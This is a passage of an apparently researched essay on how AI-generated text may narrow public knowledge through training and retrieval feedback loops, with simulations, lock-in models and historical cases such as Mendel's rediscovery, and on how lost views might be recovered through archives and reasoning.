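When AI samples cost as much as samples from the full range, the final distance from the truth was 0.09. It was 0.22 when AI samples were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were 50% cheaper. The paper describes the last two distances as 2.3 and 3.2 times the first, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

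The model also contains a force that works against the narrowing. When the public curve has thin tails, a sample from the tails improves it more and so earns a larger reward. People who notice this will pay for full-range samples despite the higher price. Peterson found that this correction works best when people revise their estimates of the rewards quickly and the AI discount is modest. Faster revision can also make up for a larger discount. (The paper prints the revision formula with a reversed sign, which would move people's estimates away from the rewards they observed.)

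Turnover between generations weakens the correction. In the default version, a new generation arrives every ten steps and treats the existing public curve as the full range of knowledge. Without turnover, the worst outcome is a stable loss of whatever the AI leaves out. Robbins expects older generations to help preserve knowledge, whereas Peterson's newcomers inherit only the narrowed public record. Both effects could occur together, and the balance would depend on how much people learn directly from one another.

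The correction also requires people to see how much closer a sample brought the public to the truth, which they usually can't do on a disputed question. Someone who reports evidence against the majority may get no reward until the majority accepts it, so rare evidence can look worthless when people most need to preserve it.

Views as rare as the minority position hardly affect Peterson's results. If the AI left out only what lies more than two standard deviations from the average, about 5% of the curve, the overall effect would be minimal. But the AI would never state a view that occupied the last 0.1% of one tail, because that view would lie well beyond the limit. A public curve missing only this 0.1% would have a distance of about 0.02 from the true curve, much less than the 0.09 that remained without any discount.

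### The study behind the "vicious cycle" reports

The model's results depend heavily on how narrow AI answers are, and a small test suggests that this varies with the prompt in real AI models. Peterson asked four AI models which philosophers had written about human well-being. An evenness score, which is 1 if every answer is equally common, rose from 0.55 to 0.86 when the prompt named a region of the world. Across all the prompts, however, the models mentioned Aristotle 4,779 times and the Persian philosopher Avicenna 83 times.

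In October 2026, press reports presented the danger as an established finding. Cawley's TechRadar article, *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (2026), used the phrase "vicious cycle" in its headline. A Ukrainian report from the same day, 24 Канал's *Штучний інтелект звужує кругозір людства і загрожує глобальним колапсом знань* (2026), attributed the warning to a Copenhagen study of 27 models. The University of Copenhagen had publicised that study, by Wright and colleagues, a week earlier in the press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026).

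According to the press release, GPT-5's answers were at least 18.7% less varied than Google's results. But in the paper, the search results were 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5's claims, which makes GPT-5's claims about 15.7% less diverse.

Wright and colleagues did not retrain models on their own output or observe readers, so the study did not test for a cycle. Diversity rose in most model families, which is some evidence against one. The study covered well-documented topics, so it also provides little evidence about rare views. The results do support Peterson's premise that people who switch from search to chatbots will, on the whole, see a narrower range of claims.

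### Search tools that retrieve a model's own answers

Many chatbots now search the web and answer from the pages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This could help a minority view, because a model could find one of the three documents with the evidence even if it had never trained on them. But the search might instead return pages that the model wrote.

Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this possibility in *RAG Collapse*. Both work for Graphite, the company that produced the estimate that models write about half of new articles. They collected web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions. In each round, the same unchanged model answered a question ten times from the pages supplied, then expanded one or more answers into online articles that it could read in the next round.

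The simulation had three versions, each treating the original pages differently. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 Chat on 101 questions that compare named things, such as the best video games, and 57 requests for advice or explanation.

| Version | What the model reads | Rounds | Comparison questions that ended in collapse | Other questions that ended in collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | Only articles based on the previous round's answers | 10 | 88.1% | 91.2% |
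| Replace One | The original pages, with one more replaced by an article each round | 20 | 88.1% | 94.7% |
| Search | The best-matching passages from a collection that keeps the originals and gains one article each round | 30 | 77.2% | 75.4% |

For comparison questions, collapse means that all ten answers mention exactly the same things. For other questions, it means GPT-5.2 judged every sampled pair of answers to be paraphrases. Across all experiments, which also included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 8% already met the definition in the first round, before the model had read any of its own articles. A control without such articles showed only ordinary variation between answers.

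The Search version is a form of accumulation, since every original page remains available. But the search tool passes on only the ten best-matching passages, so an original page can stay in the collection without influencing any answer. Keeping human text therefore protects minority views much less here than it does in training.

### Why a model's own article counts for more

A single article had a large effect. In Replace One, where the model's own article replaced one original page, 22.8% of the comparison questions had collapsed by the second round. When such articles replaced every page, 28.7% had collapsed.

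The likely reason is that models favour their own articles. Druck and Smith found a citation rate of 38.9% for these articles, compared with 9.4% for other AI-generated pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. The articles also answered the question more directly, which explains part of the gap. But among pages with top scores for directness, organisation and relevance, the rates were still 38.2% and 13.3%. Druck and Smith could not tell whether the models preferred the style of their articles or agreed with the content. The search tool also returned these articles more often than chance would predict.

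Drift contributes too, because the model reads so few pages. If an item appears in one answer in ten, and ten answers become the next round's only sources, the chance that none of them mentions it is about 35%. Items that appeared in the fewest initial answers were the most likely to disappear, but about 7% to 10% of the items that appeared in all of them also disappeared. The game *Half-Life*, for example, was in all ten first-round answers about the best video games and in none by the tenth round. When Druck and Smith ran a question about video streamers nine times, different names survived each time.

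These simulations differ from real search in ways that make collapse more likely. Each article answers exactly the question the model will face again, and no person publishes anything new on the subject. In two of the three versions, the model always reads the new article. On the web, an article would compete with everything else a search engine ranks, and commercial tools may already remove near-duplicates. Druck and Smith expect real replacement to be slower and do not claim that collapse is already happening. They studied lists and general advice instead of disputed questions, so they did not measure whether a minority argument would survive.

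In a different experiment, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured how often a search returns AI-generated pages. When 67% of the available pages were AI-generated articles in the polished style of search-engine marketing, these articles made up more than 80% of the search results. An AI page was about twice as likely to appear as a human one. The final answers remained about as accurate, so monitoring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

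Filtering out AI text might help, but ChatGPT does not seem to do this. A detector classified 42.7% of the pages ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 as at least partly AI-generated. Filters would also miss a loop that runs through human writers. Druck and Smith point out that if someone asks ChatGPT for the best films and then writes an article about them, the list comes from a model although a person wrote the text. The same could happen when someone asks for the main arguments on a disputed question and writes an essay from the answer. The essay would enter the next training pool as fresh human text, but it would not restore an argument that the model left out.

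### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that such loops can make a whole population certain of something false. In their model, *N* − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps making measurements with random errors and learns the AI's estimate, which draws on everyone's beliefs. People treat the AI as an independent source, so when their own evidence comes back through it, they count that evidence again.

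Let λ₁ be how much the AI trusts each person, and λ₂ how much each person trusts the AI, where 1 means as much as they trust themselves. Evidence that travels from the people to the AI and back has its weight multiplied by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

If each trip around the loop counts a measurement again at 0.9 times its previous weight, the counts add up to about ten times its proper weight (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …). New measurements can still correct early errors, and everyone converges on the truth. If the factor is 1.1, the weight of early evidence grows nearly 14,000-fold over 100 trips while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors dominate. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to miss the truth when the factor is above 1. With 100 people and one AI, the factor exceeds 1 when trust in each direction is only slightly more than 0.1.

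The threshold is this low only because the AI adds up everyone's confidence. Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each individual may fall as a group grows. If the AI instead gave each person a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the product would equal λ₂, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. People end up agreeing on either side of the threshold, so it determines whether they agree on the truth, not whether a minority view survives.

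Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model people who repeatedly average their beliefs with those of others and with an AI that trains on everyone's beliefs. If the AI updates too quickly, no choice of training weights reliably improves what people learn. Local AIs, each trained on nearby people or a single topic, improve learning in every case the paper covers, and replacing them with one global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, think that personalised models would only divide one large echo chamber into many small ones. A community with its own model might therefore keep a view that a global model would drop, but its members could also become overconfident in that view.

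To see how lock-in might look in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy summarised all the opinions and presented itself as an expert. The simulated people then revised their views according to how far their instructions told them to trust this expert. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. On one topic, two opposed camps had become a narrow cluster after 200 rounds. Since the same model played everyone and no new evidence arrived, the convergence may reflect the model's tendencies more than how people would behave.

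### Chatbot conversations before and after model updates

The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models through a free website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts grouped under general ones. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity is high when two randomly chosen concepts share only a very general category.

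Over the year, this diversity fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend also turned downwards at each of three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. The hypothesis predicts this pattern if each new version had learned from more recent human text. To check that the cause was not a change in who used the site, Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users. Diversity was lower after updates on all six measures, but the result was statistically significant on only two, and the main measure narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07).

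Several other explanations would fit these results. A new version may be better at certain tasks, so people use it more for those and less for others. Users may also divide their work between models, which could explain why the trends for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo went in opposite directions, though Qiu and colleagues doubt that this accounts for such large differences in moral and political concepts. The rise for GPT-3.5 Turbo might mean people were finding new uses for it. GPT-4 data were also missing for four months. A sudden change at an update makes a gradual outside trend a less likely cause, but it doesn't show which feature of the new version mattered. Nobody measured whether the new version had absorbed its users' earlier beliefs, the step that makes the loop self-reinforcing.

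The concepts in a message show what a person asked about, but people on opposite sides of a moral question may use the same ones. The diversity of concepts could therefore drop even if no minority position were lost, and a position could disappear without causing a drop. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and propose a randomised experiment in which a browser extension alters the answers that some users receive from chatbots. If researchers also recorded which positions and arguments those users later wrote about in public, they could test directly whether the altered answers change what people write.

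## Whether a lost view can be recovered

Xu and colleagues write that a "consistent and irreversible loss of information" builds up over the rounds of training if every round uses the same amount of data. This is true of a closed loop, where a view cannot return once its share reaches zero. But most views also exist outside the loop. For example, a chatbot may have learned a position that it never mentions, or a library may hold a document that is missing from every training pool.

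### Four places a view can be missing from

| Where the view is missing | Where it still exists | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|
| A model's usual output | In the model | A prompt that asks for the view, or a little more training |
| A model altogether | In the pool | Extra weight for the relevant documents in training, or a search tool that shows them to the model |
| The pool | In an archive, another developer's data or somebody's memory | A person who finds the view and puts it back |
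| All archives and living people | Nowhere | Working out the argument again, or repeating the observation if that is possible |

A model that has learned a view but never outputs it looks the same from the outside as one that never learned it. Research on "unlearning", the deliberate removal of content from a trained model, offers a way to distinguish them. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) recommends training the model further on harmless text and comparing it with a reference model retrained without the content. If the content returns only in the model being tested, that model had retained it. For the minority position in the example, the reference would be a model trained on the pool without the 1,000 documents. Retraining a small model is feasible, but few developers would retrain a large one for this test.

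Removing documents from a pool doesn't always remove the view they express. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) distinguishes undoing the effect of particular examples from removing a concept that other examples may also teach. A model that never saw the 1,000 documents could still learn the position from opponents who describe it before rebutting it, but not the evidence, which only the three documents report.

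The evidence is easy to restore while those three documents remain in the pool. If the pool has grown to ten million, ten copies of each document bring the evidence back to its original share of 3 per million. The developer only has to know which three documents to copy. Once the documents are gone, nothing in the pool shows that they are missing, so someone has to compare it with an older collection or remember that the evidence existed.

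### What a copy cannot give back

According to the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, text derived only from a copy cannot hold more information about the original than the copy does. If a photocopy has blurred a digit, nobody can recover the digit by enlarging, retyping or translating the photocopy. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to recursive training. Let *X* be the original, *D* the copy and *Z* anything made from *D* alone, such as a model or the text it writes. Then

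*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*)

where *I* is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose the lost evidence is a measurement that was equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 999. The uncertainty is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the pool contains no trace of the result, it holds zero bits about the measurement, and so will every later model and pool. If the only trace is an article reporting that the result was at least 500, the pool holds one bit, and a perfect reasoner would still have 500 equally likely values to choose from. Further rounds can lose that bit, but they can't add any more information about the measurement.

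Random sampling doesn't get around the limit, because the model can't tell a lucky guess from a wrong one. Li and colleagues describe sampling as a source of candidates from which some outside signal has to select. If *S* is such a signal, the limit rises to

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *D*) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *D*)

where the last term is whatever the signal reveals about the original beyond what the copy already does. The signal could be a proof checker, a laboratory experiment or new human text. It has to stay independent of the model. Li and colleagues trained a judge model repeatedly on its own verdicts about a fixed set of answers, and it accepted fewer each time until it rejected nearly all of them. A developer who let a model decide which reconstructed minority arguments were sound, and then trained it on those decisions, could lose good arguments in the same way.

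The inequality is much less of an obstacle to recovering arguments. A valid deduction adds no information to its premises in this technical sense, so a pool that keeps the premises contains everything needed to rebuild the deduction. Rebuilding it still takes work, which the standard theory ignores but which matters to anyone with limited time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and by that measure computation can create information. Readers therefore do lose something when a written argument disappears, but they can replace it by reasoning.

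A lost observation can be recovered only by observing the world again. This is possible for some observations, such as the boiling point of a liquid, but not for an eyewitness account or a survey of what a village believed in a certain year. Many arguments also depend on observations. Without a town's prices, a reasoner could reconstruct only the outline of an argument that a tariff lowered them. A reconstructed argument also would not show that anyone had ever made it, because what a community believed, and why, must be learned by observation.

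### Attempts to work out what a model was never told

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a direct test of whether a model can recover a lost result by reasoning. Researchers would remove a known result from a model, along with the material that leads to it, then give the model basic axioms and ask for a derivation that a proof checker could verify. This is harder than recovering a lost minority argument, because the remaining text will usually still contain most of the material that leads to the argument.

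Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on English text from before 1931, 260 billion tokens in total. They showed it a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write others. With 100 attempts per problem it solved some, but every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. Its best result was a decoder for a function that encoded a message by shifting letters, which it wrote by changing a plus to a minus. The model did infer something absent from its training text, though the prompt contained nearly the whole answer.

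Attempts to re-derive major discoveries with AI have mostly failed. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's, summarises *Nature*'s reporting on them. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900, then described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its other answers imitated the language of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

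Both the successes and the failures are hard to interpret. Later facts leak into supposedly old text through wrong dates and modern introductions. The 1930 model, for example, could name laws from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, since a right answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak.

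The failures may only reflect how weak these models are. In *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark built from historical sources, the conversational version of the 1930 model scored 22.6 on questions about the knowledge of the period, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, a modern Google model, scored 98.2. A model that scores so low on questions about its own period is a poor guide to what a strong model could work out. Researchers can't simply tell a strong model to forget later knowledge, because such instructions do not reliably remove it, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out.

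New mathematics provides better evidence about strong models. In May 2026, an AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed 80 years earlier. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom 张 cites, considers this a genuine conceptual advance, and says the AI introduced small new abstractions while combining ideas already in the literature. Rebuilding a lost argument is a similar task if its parts are still in the pool and only the combination is gone. Current models could probably rebuild many such arguments, especially where someone can check the result.

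Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that a language model could plausibly have done the deductions of general relativity if someone had given it Einstein's assumptions, but could not have formed those assumptions from the scarce data of the time. The argument rests on one historical case, which is limited support for the conclusion that models are "structurally incapable" of forming such assumptions. If the argument is even partly right, the minority arguments hardest to recover are those that start from an unusual premise rather than take many steps from familiar ones. A surviving statement of the minority position would help, since a user can ask for the best case for it and the model can work backwards from the conclusion.

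Models seem worse at deciding what to observe. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) placed twelve language models in simulated worlds with altered physical laws. The models could move objects and build tools, but had no research task and no hint that anything was unusual. Only one of them discovered any of the altered laws. Nothing a model has read would reveal an altered law, and the same is true of a lost observation. *SciGame* (2026), a benchmark that also alters scientific laws, gives models no observations, a preset series of observations or the chance to choose their own experiments. This separates failures in choosing experiments from failures in interpreting observations. A model that succeeded with the preset series but not with its own experiments could repeat a lost observation only if someone told it what to measure.

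### Mendel's paper, 1866 to 1900

Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brünn (now Brno), published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866. He obtained forty reprints, and according to *Mendel and Darwin*, historians know what happened to only a few of them. Other authors cited the paper several times over the next 34 years without grasping its main point, as *Johann Gregor Mendel* recounts. Charles Darwin owned a book that summarised the experiments, but nobody had cut open the pages with the summaries.

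In 1900, three botanists working on plant hybrids, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich Tschermak, published results that matched Mendel's. Correns wrote, "I thought that I had found something new," but then acknowledged that Mendel had reached the same results and explanation. All three insisted that they had read Mendel only after doing their own experiments. This is doubtful at least for Correns, because *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth* dates his first encounter with Mendel's paper to 1896.

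How much the surviving copies of Mendel's paper contributed to the recovery depends on the disputed question of whether the botanists worked independently. If they did, they recovered the laws of inheritance by repeating the observations, and would have done so even if every copy had been lost. If Correns learned from the paper first, a copy directly helped to restore the view. In either case, only the copies preserved the results of Mendel's experiments and could show that he had found the laws first.

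A few copies can be enough if they are in different places. If each of the forty had only a 5% chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survived would be 87%. For the three documents with the evidence, the chance would be 14%, or less if all three were on one website that could close.

The copies had little influence until someone had a reason to consult them. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* lists several explanations for the neglect, including the journal's small circulation and other botanists' failure to recognise the work's importance. More copies might have fixed the circulation problem but not the failure of recognition. By 1900, botanists who were crossing plants themselves had a question that the paper answered.

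People can miss a surviving record even when they are looking for it. *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement* describes an 1861 newspaper item about Mendel's experiments that searches for his name had failed to find. The newspaper spelled his name "Mendl", and the software that converted the scanned Gothic type into text rendered it as "Wenol" in one place and "Mc »dl" in another. A search for the German word for fertilisation found the item.

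The rediscovery of Mendel's work doesn't show how often neglected evidence returns, because findings that nobody rediscovered don't appear in histories of science. His findings were also easy to recover in one respect, since anyone with a garden could grow peas.

### Archives and labels in 2025 and 2026

An archive date before 2022 is enough to identify text as human, but for later pages the publisher must label the text or software must classify it. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that earlier studies describe how collapse unfolds but give no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled corpus is contaminated.

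Preserving newer writing depends on continued archiving, which publishers have begun to restrict. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, stores dated copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine. In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026), Mark Graham, who runs the Wayback Machine, responded to reports that The Guardian, The New York Times and Reddit were restricting archiving. The three organizations were mainly concerned that AI companies were using the archive to obtain their content. Forbes counted 23 major news sites that block the archive's crawler, according to Sandlin's *Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition* (2026). By early June, about 340 local news outlets were also blocking it, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026).

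These publishers have a real grievance, since an archive can give developers free access to articles that the publishers sell. But the restrictions weaken a safeguard against the effects of AI text. Techdirt's *Blocking The Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026) compares the restrictions to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies. A publisher may keep its own archive, but the record then depends on one company's survival and its willingness to grant access. *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA* (Fines Schlumberger, 2026) describes similar pressure on other free collections, including Wikipedia and open repositories of software and research.

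Small communities are especially vulnerable to these restrictions because a local paper may hold the only written account of what residents said at a public meeting, whereas a national dispute is recorded in many places. Many of the local sites that limit archiving belong to five of the seven largest local newspaper publishers in the United States, according to a Nieman Lab analysis quoted by Techdirt. A decision by one of these companies can affect the records of many towns.

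Collections of older text favour languages that already have plenty of it. Levine and colleagues, who are native English speakers, used mainly English because checking the sources requires close familiarity with them. They estimate that their collection could grow to well over a trillion tokens, and consider adding other languages a high priority. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. Even at three tokens per word, that is less than 4% of the English collection. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) did similar work for Classical Chinese.

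The Polish project also shows that a fairly small collection can exclude later material. Its larger model needed 0.89 bits per byte to encode words of the period and 3.95 for modern words. Bielik, a modern Polish model, needed 1.39 for the period words and 1.26 for the modern ones. A second test, with modern words that the project had not used to filter its documents, gave almost the same result.

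But Polish and Classical Chinese both have long printed traditions. A language with few printed books has no comparable store of early text, and communities that passed on their views mainly by speech left even less. Scanning the surviving text can also introduce errors. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that the makers of the 1930 English model avoided modern image-reading models because these can insert present-day facts into old documents. An editor could catch such an insertion in a famous English book by checking another copy, but a pamphlet in a small language may have no other copy.

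Many small communities therefore depend mainly on living people to recover a lost view. These people can write it down again or let someone record them, even if no developer kept their earlier documents. This is possible only while somebody remembers the view. If the last people who remember an event die before anyone records their accounts, nobody can recover what they knew by reasoning alone.
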